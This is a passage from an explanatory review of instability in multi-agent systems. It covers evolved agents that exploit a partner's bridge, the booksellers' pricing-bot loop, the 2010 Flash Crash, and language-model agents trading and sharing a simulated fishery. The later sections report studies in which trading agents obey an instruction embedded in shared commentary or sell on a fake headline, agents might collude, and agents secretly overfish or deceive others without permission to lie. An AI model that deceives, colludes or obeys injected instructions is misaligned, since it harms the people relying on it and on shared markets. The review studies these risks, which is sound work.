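The pairing of B and F was the most turbulent. *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems* (Barnes, 2021) divides the pair's history into four phases. During the first 500,000 generations, B lost its ability to reach the goal, while F had a fitness of 0.7 or more most of the time. Over the next 400,000, F's fitness was mostly at least 0.9, and B's moved between 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. B's fitness was 0.4 when it lost fitness by placing one stone but collected only one resource, because F had not placed the other stone. It was 0.9 when F did place the other stone, and 0.7 when B built the whole bridge itself. In the third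 phase, the two agents shared the work of building the bridge. B then began to lose its ability to place stones, F evolved to build the whole bridge, and B ended up exploiting F.

When F reliably builds the bridge, every stone that B adds lowers B's fitness, so selection removes B's skill. In contrast, tit-for-tat is undermined by neutral drift. Measuring B's fitness would not reveal the loss of skill, because B's fitness is highest when it depends on F completely.

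Other pairs reached a similar result in different ways. Agents D and F both fell to 0.5 at first, until D learned to build again and F began to exploit it. D and G shared the work of building for about 150,000 generations, but G was too unreliable, so D evolved to build alone.

### Three ways to measure volatility

Barnes and colleagues measure volatility by following the fitness of the best agent in a population from one generation to the next. Their first metric, borrowed from finance, is the standard deviation of this fitness over the whole run. The second adds up the sizes of all changes between consecutive generations, and the third counts those changes regardless of size.

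Suppose the best fitness in five consecutive generations is 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.20. The best fitness changes twice, falling by 0.3 and then rising by 0.5, so the sizes of the changes add up to 0.8.

The standard deviation alone is not enough to measure instability, because it ignores the order of the values. Over 500,000 generations, a population that spends the first half of the run at 0.5 and the second half at 1.0 changes once, while one that alternates between those values every generation changes 499,999 times. Both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

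A population that fails steadily can score low on all three metrics, so Barnes recommends reading them together with fitness. The metrics also give changes of the same size the same weight, so a move from 0.7 to 0.9, both successes, adds as much to the total as a fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

### What sharing the river changed

To see whether the first results held more generally, Barnes and colleagues evolved 100 agents from random weights, once alone and once with a randomly generated partner. They analysed only one agent in each pair. On average, the best fitness changed 5.37 times in a solo run and 150 times in a shared run.

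A few extreme runs account for much of this difference. The median was 1 change in solo runs and 10 in shared runs. One shared run had 3,967 changes, more than a quarter of the total for all 100. The median solo run had a total change of only 0.5, which suggests that a typical solo population was steady because it learned to collect the nearer resource and then never improved.

The share of agents that succeeded rose from 23 per cent alone to 50 per cent with a partner. In both cases, 23 per cent built a whole bridge themselves. The additional successes depended on what the partner did, with 22 agents exploiting their partner's bridge and 5 sharing the work of building one.

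The shared runs were also three times as long, at 1.5 million generations instead of 500,000. The mean number of changes per 100,000 generations was 1.1 alone and 10.0 with a partner. That rate was about 9 times as high with a partner, while the raw count was 28 times as high. The median rate was about 3 times as high.

These rates are only a rough correction, because changes may not occur at a steady pace. If solo populations change mainly while they are first learning the task, running them for longer would lower their rate and widen the gap. If shared populations change more often late in a run, as they come to depend on each other, comparing only their first 500,000 generations would show a smaller gap. Run length also affects the comparison of success rates, since some of the 77 solo agents that failed might have succeeded with another million generations.

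For a later paper, *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues (2021) ran both conditions for the same length, 500,000 generations. The mean number of changes was 12.5 for agents alone and 174 for agents with a partner, and the medians were 4 and 35. Success rose from 37 per cent alone to 68 per cent with a partner. These agents had 18 hidden neurons instead of 4, so the figures cannot be used to correct the earlier ones, but they show that a partner can greatly increase both volatility and success even when the runs are equally long.

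### Copying the typical agent

If agents cannot perceive what is disturbing them, a designer can still change how they evolve. Barnes and colleagues borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between actions people choose as a means to a goal and actions they perform out of custom. Ordinary selection represents the first kind, which they call goal-rational action. To represent the second, traditional action, they change how the population replaces its losers. On average, in nine generations out of ten, the loser's replacement is a normal offspring of the two winners, and in the other it is an agent whose every weight is the median of that weight across the population.

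The median agent represents the typical member of its own population and contains no information about the partner. The rule may reduce volatility because extreme values have little effect on a median, so a few unusual networks cannot pull the population far from what most members already do. However, the median agent may not work well, since its weights may come from networks that solve the task in different ways.

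When B was paired with F, traditional action shortened the period in which B failed, and the two agents ended up sharing the cost at 0.9 each. D and G also cooperated for longer. Traditional action made little difference to E and F, but it harmed J and C, which both lost the ability to build for around 100,000 generations. This had not happened under ordinary selection.

Across the 100 shared runs, traditional action cut the mean number of changes from 150 to 64.4. The median fell only from 10 to 7.5, so much of the reduction came from the most volatile runs. Without the most volatile run in each set, the means would be about 112 and 53.

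The statistical evidence is weak. The standard deviation and the number of changes were significantly lower, but the total size of the changes was not. The result for the number of changes was barely below the usual 0.05 threshold in a one-sided test for a reduction (p = 0.049), and was not significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.098). The threshold also does not account for testing three metrics at once. All the effects were small by the usual standards, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.20. When agents evolved alone, traditional action had no significant effect on any of the metrics.

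Barnes and colleagues conclude that traditional action reduces volatility without sacrificing fitness. Success was slightly lower with traditional action: 46 per cent rather than 50 per cent in the shared runs, and 17 per cent rather than 23 per cent when agents were alone. The differences in fitness were not statistically significant, but 100 runs could easily be too few to detect a small reduction.

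In preliminary trials, inserting median agents in 20 or 30 per cent of generations reduced the population's diversity and made new solutions harder to find, while inserting them in fewer than 10 per cent had little effect.

### Random newcomers

A median agent might calm a population merely by interrupting normal selection. To check this, Barnes and colleagues tried a third rule, under which the loser's replacement has a 10 per cent chance of being an agent with completely random weights. The effect was very different:

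| Rule and setting | Success | Mean changes | Median changes | Mean changes per 100,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection, alone | 23% | 5.37 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary selection, shared | 50% | 150 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Traditional action, alone | 17% | 5.15 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Traditional action, shared | 46% | 64.4 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Random newcomers, alone | 100% | 9.88 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Random newcomers, shared | 100% | 4,560 | 188 | 304 |

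Random newcomers probably succeed so often because the task is mainly a search problem. A population stuck at 0.5 would have to pass through worse behaviours to reach 0.7 by small steps, while a newcomer can start beyond them. Most newcomers will be useless, but a population receives about 50,000 of them over 500,000 generations and needs only one that can build a bridge.

In the shared runs, 54 per cent of these agents finished by exploiting their partner, 42 per cent built the bridge alone and 4 per cent shared the work. Barnes warns that an exploiting population could fail for a long time if its partner left or changed, and prefers traditional action where predictability matters.

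This volatility seems to have done little harm in the same experiments. With random newcomers, the best agent in a shared run reached its goal in more than 99 per cent of generations on average, compared with about 37 per cent under either of the other rules. Most of the thousands of changes must therefore have been between successful payoffs, as when an agent alternates between building a bridge and using its partner's. The average change was about 0.22, which fits moves between payoffs of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

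The solo runs suggest how long an abandoned population might take to recover. Populations that started from random weights and received random newcomers spent an average of about 31,000 generations without a successful agent. That would be a long failure for a system in use, but populations under ordinary selection spent about 416,000 of their 500,000 generations without one.

These figures cover only the best of 25 agents. If a system had to use a randomly chosen agent, the steady supply of untested newcomers would matter much more.

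### Neurons that can switch off

Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, because both depend on the same weights. In animal brains, chemical signals can temporarily change how neurons respond without erasing what the animal has learned. This is called neuromodulation, and Barnes and colleagues built a simple version of it.

In the larger network, each hidden neuron can evolve into a type that switches off. This type works normally when the sum of its inputs is positive, but sends 0 to the next layer when the sum is negative, where an ordinary neuron would send a negative signal. Its weights don't change, so it works normally again as soon as the sum is positive. This lets one network behave differently in different situations. Each new offspring has a 15 per cent chance that one of its hidden neurons will change type.

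With neuromodulatory neurons, success rose from 37 to 77 per cent for agents alone and from 68 to 94 per cent for agents that evolved with a fixed partner. Fitness also became less steady, as the mean number of changes rose from 12.5 to 20.3 for agents alone and from 174 to 373 for those with a partner.

Neuromodulation also helped agents that first evolved alone for 500,000 generations and then with a partner for another 500,000. By the end, 99 per cent of agents with neuromodulation succeeded, compared with 73 per cent of those without it. Half of the agents with neuromodulation were exploiting their partner, and 47 per cent were building the whole bridge. The mean number of changes over the full million generations was 1,130 with neuromodulation and 321 without.

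Barnes and colleagues also tested a safer river that agents could not fall into. Without neuromodulation, the success rate rose only from 37 to 40 per cent for agents alone and fell to 61 per cent for agents with a partner. The danger of drowning therefore contributed little to the difficulty, which came mainly from learning to build the bridge.

They found no particular arrangement of switchable neurons that led to success. The evolved networks had at least 3 of them and never all 18, but even the most common arrangement appeared in only a few of the 100 runs.

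### Partners that come and go

A fixed partner becomes part of a predictable environment, which is what makes it safe to exploit. Barnes therefore ran experiments in which each generation brought a new random partner. In some of these, an agent also had to perform the task alone. Its fitness was then the sum of its results in a solo trial and a shared trial, or in two of each. The table shows the percentage of agents that reached the goal in every trial at the end of 500,000 generations:

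| Trials in each generation | Partner | Ordinary network | With neuromodulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | Fixed | 68% | 94% |
| One shared | Changing | 60% | 86% |
| One solo, one shared | Fixed | 37% | 66% |
| One solo, one shared | Changing | 28% | 67% |
| Two solo, two shared | Fixed | 26% | 66% |
| Two solo, two shared | Changing | 27% | 79% |

In the experiments with four trials, "fixed" means that the agent evolved with two partners, one for each shared trial.

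Solo trials address the problem that B and F illustrate. A population that relies on its partner's bridges loses fitness in the solo trial, so selection still favours the ability to build. With an ordinary network and one trial of each kind, 37 per cent of agents with a fixed partner could succeed alone, the same percentage as when agents evolved alone.

Changing partners seemed to protect the skill further in agents with neuromodulation. In the experiments with one trial of each kind, 77 per cent of these agents succeeded alone if their partners changed, compared with 66 per cent if the partner was fixed. With two trials of each kind, the figures were about 85 and 66 per cent. Changing partners did not consistently help agents with ordinary networks.

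Barnes also reports a shift from exploitation to cooperation. When agents with neuromodulation had one shared trial and a fixed partner, 50 per cent ended up exploiting their partner and none shared the work. With changing partners, 24 per cent exploited and 59 per cent shared. When agents with changing partners also had a solo trial, none exploited their partners and 57 per cent shared the work. The same network can succeed alone and also share, because an agent that keeps adding stones until it can cross will place two when it is alone but only one if its partner has already placed the other.

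This evidence for cooperation is weaker than it looks because Barnes gave all 100 runs the same sequence of random partners to make them comparable. The final results therefore show how 100 agents behaved with the same last partner. If that partner happened to place exactly one stone, many agents would earn 0.9 and none could earn 1.0, whatever they would have done with a different partner. Averaging over many partners would show how much of the shift was real. The solo results do not have this problem.

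*Overcoming Dynamicity with Plasticity* (Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues, 2022) reports that neuromodulation improves fitness more as the environment becomes more variable. In the table, the gain is 26 percentage points with one shared trial and a fixed partner, and 52 points with four trials and changing partners.

Barnes found that in highly variable environments, neuromodulation let agents reach their goals more often and with less volatility. Success and steadiness therefore conflict in only some of these experiments. Neuromodulation may help in variable environments because evolution has to rewrite an ordinary network whenever conditions change, while a network that can switch its behaviour may already have a suitable response.

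### Beyond two agents

None of these experiments had more than two agents on the grid at once. Barnes and colleagues expect interference to be harder to withstand with more agents, but caution that the results could change drastically with the number of agents, the task and the environment.

A bridge needs two stones however many agents use it, so in a group of ten, at least eight could cross without placing a stone. The temptation to wait might grow with the size of the group, and so might the number of agents that fail when a single builder changes its behaviour. But a larger group also has more potential builders, so losing any one of them could matter less. Which effect is stronger would depend on how many agents kept the ability to build, and selection works against that ability in any agent that can rely on another's bridge.

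## Pricing and trading programs: feedback between systems built separately

The agents at the river unsettled each other by evolving, but programs with fixed rules can also unsettle each other if each reacts to what the other has just done. This happened to two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon in 2011, and on a much larger scale to trading programs in the US financial markets on 6 May 2010.

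### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for over a million dollars each, according to Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the two prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

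Eisen kept checking the page and worked out the rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a markup.

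Over a full cycle, these rules multiply bordeebook's price by

1.270589 × 0.9983 = 1.2684,

an increase of about 27 per cent. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two cycles give about $3,536,675, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. Ten cycles give $23,698,697, which is only $41 more than the peak he reported, $23,698,655.93. The dates fit too. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which quotes CNN, Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, or one cycle a day for ten days. With so close a match, nothing else can have had much influence on the price, including the used copies at $35.54.

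If the sellers' factors are a and b, the price after n cycles is the starting price times (ab)ⁿ. It grows without limit if ab is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if ab is below 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook of more than 0.17 per cent would have started a climb. If ab is exactly 1, the price stays wherever it happens to be, and a mistyped price would never correct itself. Two rules of this kind therefore have no stable price above zero. (Delay causes swings in Huberman and Hogg's model, but here it only set the pace of the climb.)

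The price can settle if at least one rule also depends on something other than the rival's price. Suppose bordeebook had valued the book at $100 and charged the average of that value and its usual markup over profnath. Its price would then have been

50 + 0.5 × 1.270589 × profnath's price.

Each cycle now multiplies any deviation by 0.634, so the price settles at about $137. A cap would also have stopped the climb. With a cap of $200, bordeebook's price would have stayed at $200 and profnath's at $199.66. Those prices are stable, but they depend entirely on the cap.

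On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as high. Resetting a price doesn't change the factors used to calculate it, so if both sellers had kept their rules, the book would have been back at $2.2 million in about 41 days.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US stock indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

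The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. News of the European debt crisis had made traders nervous, and offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reproduces the regulators' summary, quotes a *New York Times* article in which officials identify the seller as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

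High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had accumulated. The price fell 3 per cent in those four minutes. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose.

The program's rule treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when the same contracts pass back and forth between traders who don't want to keep them. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands m times in the following minute. The program would then sell another 0.09m contracts in response, so its sales would grow from one minute to the next if m exceeded about 11. This is the booksellers' condition again, with 0.09m in place of ab. Real trading was less regular, but contracts circulated rapidly. In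 the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

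Many individual stocks were still falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive risk. Many then offered to trade less or withdrew altogether. Some sell orders were filled at prices as low as a cent a share because the only bids left were placeholders that market makers post to satisfy their obligations, and some buy orders were filled at $100,000 a share. By about 3:00 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

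### Who caused it?

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. They classified more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and the size of the position each built up. Only 16 accounts were high-frequency traders, but they generated 29 per cent of the volume on the day of the crash. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Another 179 accounts, which the researchers called market makers, traded in a similar way but less often, and never held more than 1,500 contracts between them.

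These limits matter because long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Even at their largest holdings, the high-frequency traders and market makers could have absorbed less than a fifth of this excess. Most of the excess contracts went to traders who probably bought E-minis while selling the equivalent shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

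The high-frequency traders don't seem to have changed their behaviour when the crash began. On ordinary days they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in this pattern as the price collapsed, although the market makers' behaviour did change. So a strategy that had caused no crash on the three previous days helped to deepen one when a large seller arrived and buyers were scarce. What happened in those few minutes can be explained without selection among trading programs, which takes place over months or years as firms copy profitable programs and drop others.

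The high-frequency traders' share of the blame is less clear. In a 2014 version of the same study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they drew no causal conclusion from the link between the traders' holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

The role of the large sale is also disputed. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately against existing bids. If so, the program waited for buyers and did not push the price down directly. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They also suggest that the prices of E-minis and of a separate fund that tracks the same index may have stopped moving together as they usually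 do. In 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains contested.

The timing of the fund's sales suggests that their size alone was not enough to cause the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and roughly 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising fast. It was then selling more than twice as quickly, but buyers had returned. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", which fits this evidence better than any account that relies on a single trader.

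### What a pause can stabilise

The safeguard that stopped E-mini trading is called Stop Logic. It suspends trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6 per cent at the time. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Traders can still submit, change or cancel orders during the suspension, and an auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

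A pause like this interrupts the loop in which programs react to one another's latest trades and gives slower buyers time to respond. The recovery on 6 May began right after the pause, which suggests the pause helped, but we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without it.

However, a pause cannot create buyers. If investors have good reason to think that shares are worth less, the market will reopen at a lower price, and a strict limit on price changes would only delay the fall and keep people from selling in the meantime. A pause also does not change the rules that programs follow. If Amazon had suspended sales of *The Making of a Fly* for a week, the price would have started rising again from where it stopped.

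The effect of a pause also depends on who stops trading. Stop Logic paused both buyers and sellers. In the stock market, firms' own pauses removed many of the buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving, so precautions that protected each firm made the whole market less stable. Later that month, US exchanges proposed a pause that would apply to everyone. According to the SEC, trading in any S&P 500 stock would stop for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes.

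### Language models as traders

Language-model agents now trade with real money. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*). According to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, AI agents operate over 30 per cent of the accounts on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The same commentary reports that in April 2026 a Bank of England committee saw no systemic risk yet from the financial system's use of such AI, but expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

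Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She was concerned that agents that respond in the same way to the same prompts could amplify a shock (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). In November, her colleague Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could also collude and make it harder for others to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Both warnings are forecasts, based mainly on evidence from simulations.

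Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of a single language model that could see the true value. For all three models they tested, the price followed the true value more closely when there were more copies.

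Every agent then received the same commentary, which stated that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the price is 100 and the true value has just risen to 120, an agent that believes the commentary puts the value between 92 and 96, so it sells when it should buy. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, which was higher than in a market of only random traders. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions.

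Adding more agents doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of N agents each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010 from the trading decisions of seven models. A hundred such agents would have a variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if their errors were independent. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. But with only seven models, one or two unusual ones could account for much of this pattern.

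Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then simulated markets with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, the price fell 9.2 per cent without these agents and 17.3 per cent with 400 agents that sold when prices dropped. In other runs, a single fake headline led all 400 agents to sell everything within one decision cycle, and the market crashed every time. The trading pause that US exchanges now use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two controls outside the language model prevented both the headline crashes and the deeper fall. One froze an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set a hard limit on the agent's losses.

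## Language-model agents sharing a fishery: when a common resource survives

Agents that draw on the same fishery, aquifer or energy store face a social dilemma, because each gains from what it takes but all lose if the stock shrinks. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of language-model agents could manage such a resource.

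In the main scenario, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake for 12 months. Each month, each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

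### How a small excess empties the lake

If the lake holds S tons at the start of a month and the agents catch H tons in total, the next month starts with

min(100, 2(S − H)).

From a full lake, five agents can take 10 tons each, and the 50 tons left double to 100. They could do this forever.

If one of the five takes 11 tons every month, the second month starts with 98 tons, and the next four with 94, 86, 70 and 38. In month 6 the lake can no longer supply the 51 tons the agents try to take. If all five take 11 tons, the fish run out in month 4.

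Even if the agent takes 11 tons only once and everyone then takes 10, the shortfall doubles every month and the lake runs out of fish in month 7. A fixed catch of 10 tons each is therefore an unstable equilibrium. With a fixed catch of 9 tons each, the stock returns to 100 from any level above 90 but shrinks from any level below it. Agents can recover from larger shocks only if they adjust their catch to the stock.

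Piatti and colleagues measured how many months the resource lasted and the survival rate, which is the share of runs that reached month 12. They also measured equality between agents, how often agents took more than the sustainable amount, and efficiency, which is the total catch as a share of the 600 tons that careful fishing would yield. A group can have a perfect survival rate while barely fishing. Emptying the lake in the first month still gives an efficiency of about 17 per cent.

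### The results of 2024 and their replication

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53 per cent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47, GPT-4-turbo at 40 and Qwen-110B at 20. Most of the other models emptied the resource in the first month or two.

When agents running the four best models could not communicate, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit. The fishery's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

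Piatti and colleagues then tried "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the correct limit and said the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than that. Groups survived four months longer on average.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiments with three runs per setup. The models from the original study passed or failed as they had before. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months in every run, while GPT-4o-mini lasted one month. With the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini also survived every run and caught the ideal 120 tons per agent. Even with the sentence, the two Llama 2 models emptied the lake in the first month.

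### Models of 2025 and 2026

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on the same lake with one added rule. Each agent needs 7 tons per round and can save any surplus, but an agent that cannot cover its needs starves and leaves the game. The five agents need 35 tons in total, and a full lake can supply 50. The table shows the results of five runs per model:

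| Model | Lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves | Lasts 12 rounds with at least one agent left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 100% |

Newer models do not reliably solve the problem, though the list leaves out the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two lowest-ranked models failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished and its lake stayed stable, but most of its agents starved, leaving an average of only 1.6 out of five alive at the end.

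GPT-5.4 Mini had an efficiency of exactly 70 per cent, which is what a catch of 7 tons each would give. That catch is sustainable in a lake of 100 tons. When Rehm gradually cut the lake's capacity to 56 tons, all five GPT-5.4 Mini runs ended in round 7. With a steady total catch of 35 tons, a stock of 56 tons falls to 42 after regrowth and then to 14, which is too little for the third catch.

### Why do agents overfish?

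Agents might overfish a lake until no fish are left because they cannot work out how much fishing it can sustain, because they know but prefer to take more, or because they cannot rely on the others to limit their catch. Most of the experiments fit more than one of these explanations.

There is good evidence that many of the 2024 models could not work out the sustainable catch. Piatti and colleagues gave each model sets of 150 test problems. When a model had to choose a catch without group discussion, it chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. More capable models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation alone proves little, but the universalization results support the same explanation. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that prompts with explicit numbers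 consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. If the agents had known the limit and lacked only goodwill, the ethical prompts should have worked at least as well.

However, when every agent receives the same number, each can also use it to predict what the others will do. Giving the number privately to one agent would separate the two effects.

Survival also depends on how the task is described, not just on arithmetic. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where agents had to remove rubbish, keeping the mathematical structure the same. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B had lasted one month in the fishery but lasted all 12 in the house. There, the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. They were probably drawing on familiar habits about household chores rather than calculating.

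If the other agents in GovSim each take 10 tons in the first month, an agent that takes everything they leave gets 60 tons. It would get 120 tons by fishing sustainably for 12 months. A selfish agent that cares about the whole year therefore has no reason to empty the lake at once, though it could gain by overfishing slightly while the others make up for it, or by taking what is left in the final month.

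Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Draining the Energy Commons*, using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of a model shared a renewable energy reserve, and each had instructions to keep its own electricity running. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum rate of renewal, and overdrew it when demand was higher. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The models behaved as if they were much less patient than that. Distrust could have produced the same pattern, since the agents could not talk to each other or see what the others withdrew.

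Agents use conversation to tell one another what catch is sustainable, so removing communication tests more than whether they can rely on one another. Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups show that both knowledge and reliance matter. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, heard from the others what a sustainable catch was, and cut back. The lake survived in all three runs. With two GPT-4o-mini agents it survived in only one run in three, and with three it collapsed in the first month. The DeepSeek-V3 agents knew the limit and respected it, but could not prevent these collapses. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) likewise shows a resource collapsing when one greedy agent secretly overfishes and the rest cooperate. Even a good agreement can come too late. If the group catches 60 tons in the first month, the lake recovers only to 80, and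 keeping a promise to take 10 tons each from then on would empty it in month 4.

Curvo and colleagues attribute the first-month collapses mainly to agents being unable to talk before their first harvest. That cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4-turbo agents had the same restriction and survived every run. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents each think through their role, the task and a plan, and all arrive at 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. The learning programs in *Kant-Q* (2026), which are not language models, look for the catch that would be best if everyone took the same amount. They also settle on 10 tons each and survive all 12 months. Identical agents can therefore coordinate without talking if their reasoning leads them to the same number. In a mixed group, an agent has less reason to assume that the others will reason as it does.

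### Reputation and sanctions

If agents cannot rely on one another, an institution might help by rewarding good behaviour. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a reputation system. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words, gave it a score between −1 and 1, and decided whether to stay connected. Agents could also gossip. The researchers ran each of three games five times: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. Cooperation over the last five rounds was 93, 85 and 98 per cent respectively with the system, and 9, 19 and 17 per cent without it. Removing only gossip lowered cooperation slightly, to 90, 81 and 96 per cent, but with gossip and no reputations it was only 46, 29 and 26 per cent.

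These effects are large, but none of the games involved a renewable resource. Much of the benefit seems to come from cooperators clustering together and cutting off defectors. Agents sharing a lake can refuse to deal with an overfisher, but that doesn't stop it from taking their fish. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) offers more relevant evidence from a game about a shared biosphere. Depletion fell when agents had a record of whether their neighbours had kept their word and could see how much of the biosphere remained. Some agents deceived others even without permission to lie, so a record of what agents do is probably more useful than a record of what they promise.

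Sanctions have worked less well. In public goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot, people contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round if they can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the same option slightly reduced contributions among language models, because they punished the wrong players. Agents that had been punished in one round were also about as likely as the others to punish someone in the next.

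Even punishing the right agents may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents with assigned strategies identified defectors accurately, but defectors still took over by the second iteration when the model chose the size of the penalties. Cooperation spread when the experimenters set high penalties. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out that punishment also creates a second social dilemma. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes free-riders, but the punisher is left worse off, so each agent would rather leave it to others.

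### Elected leaders

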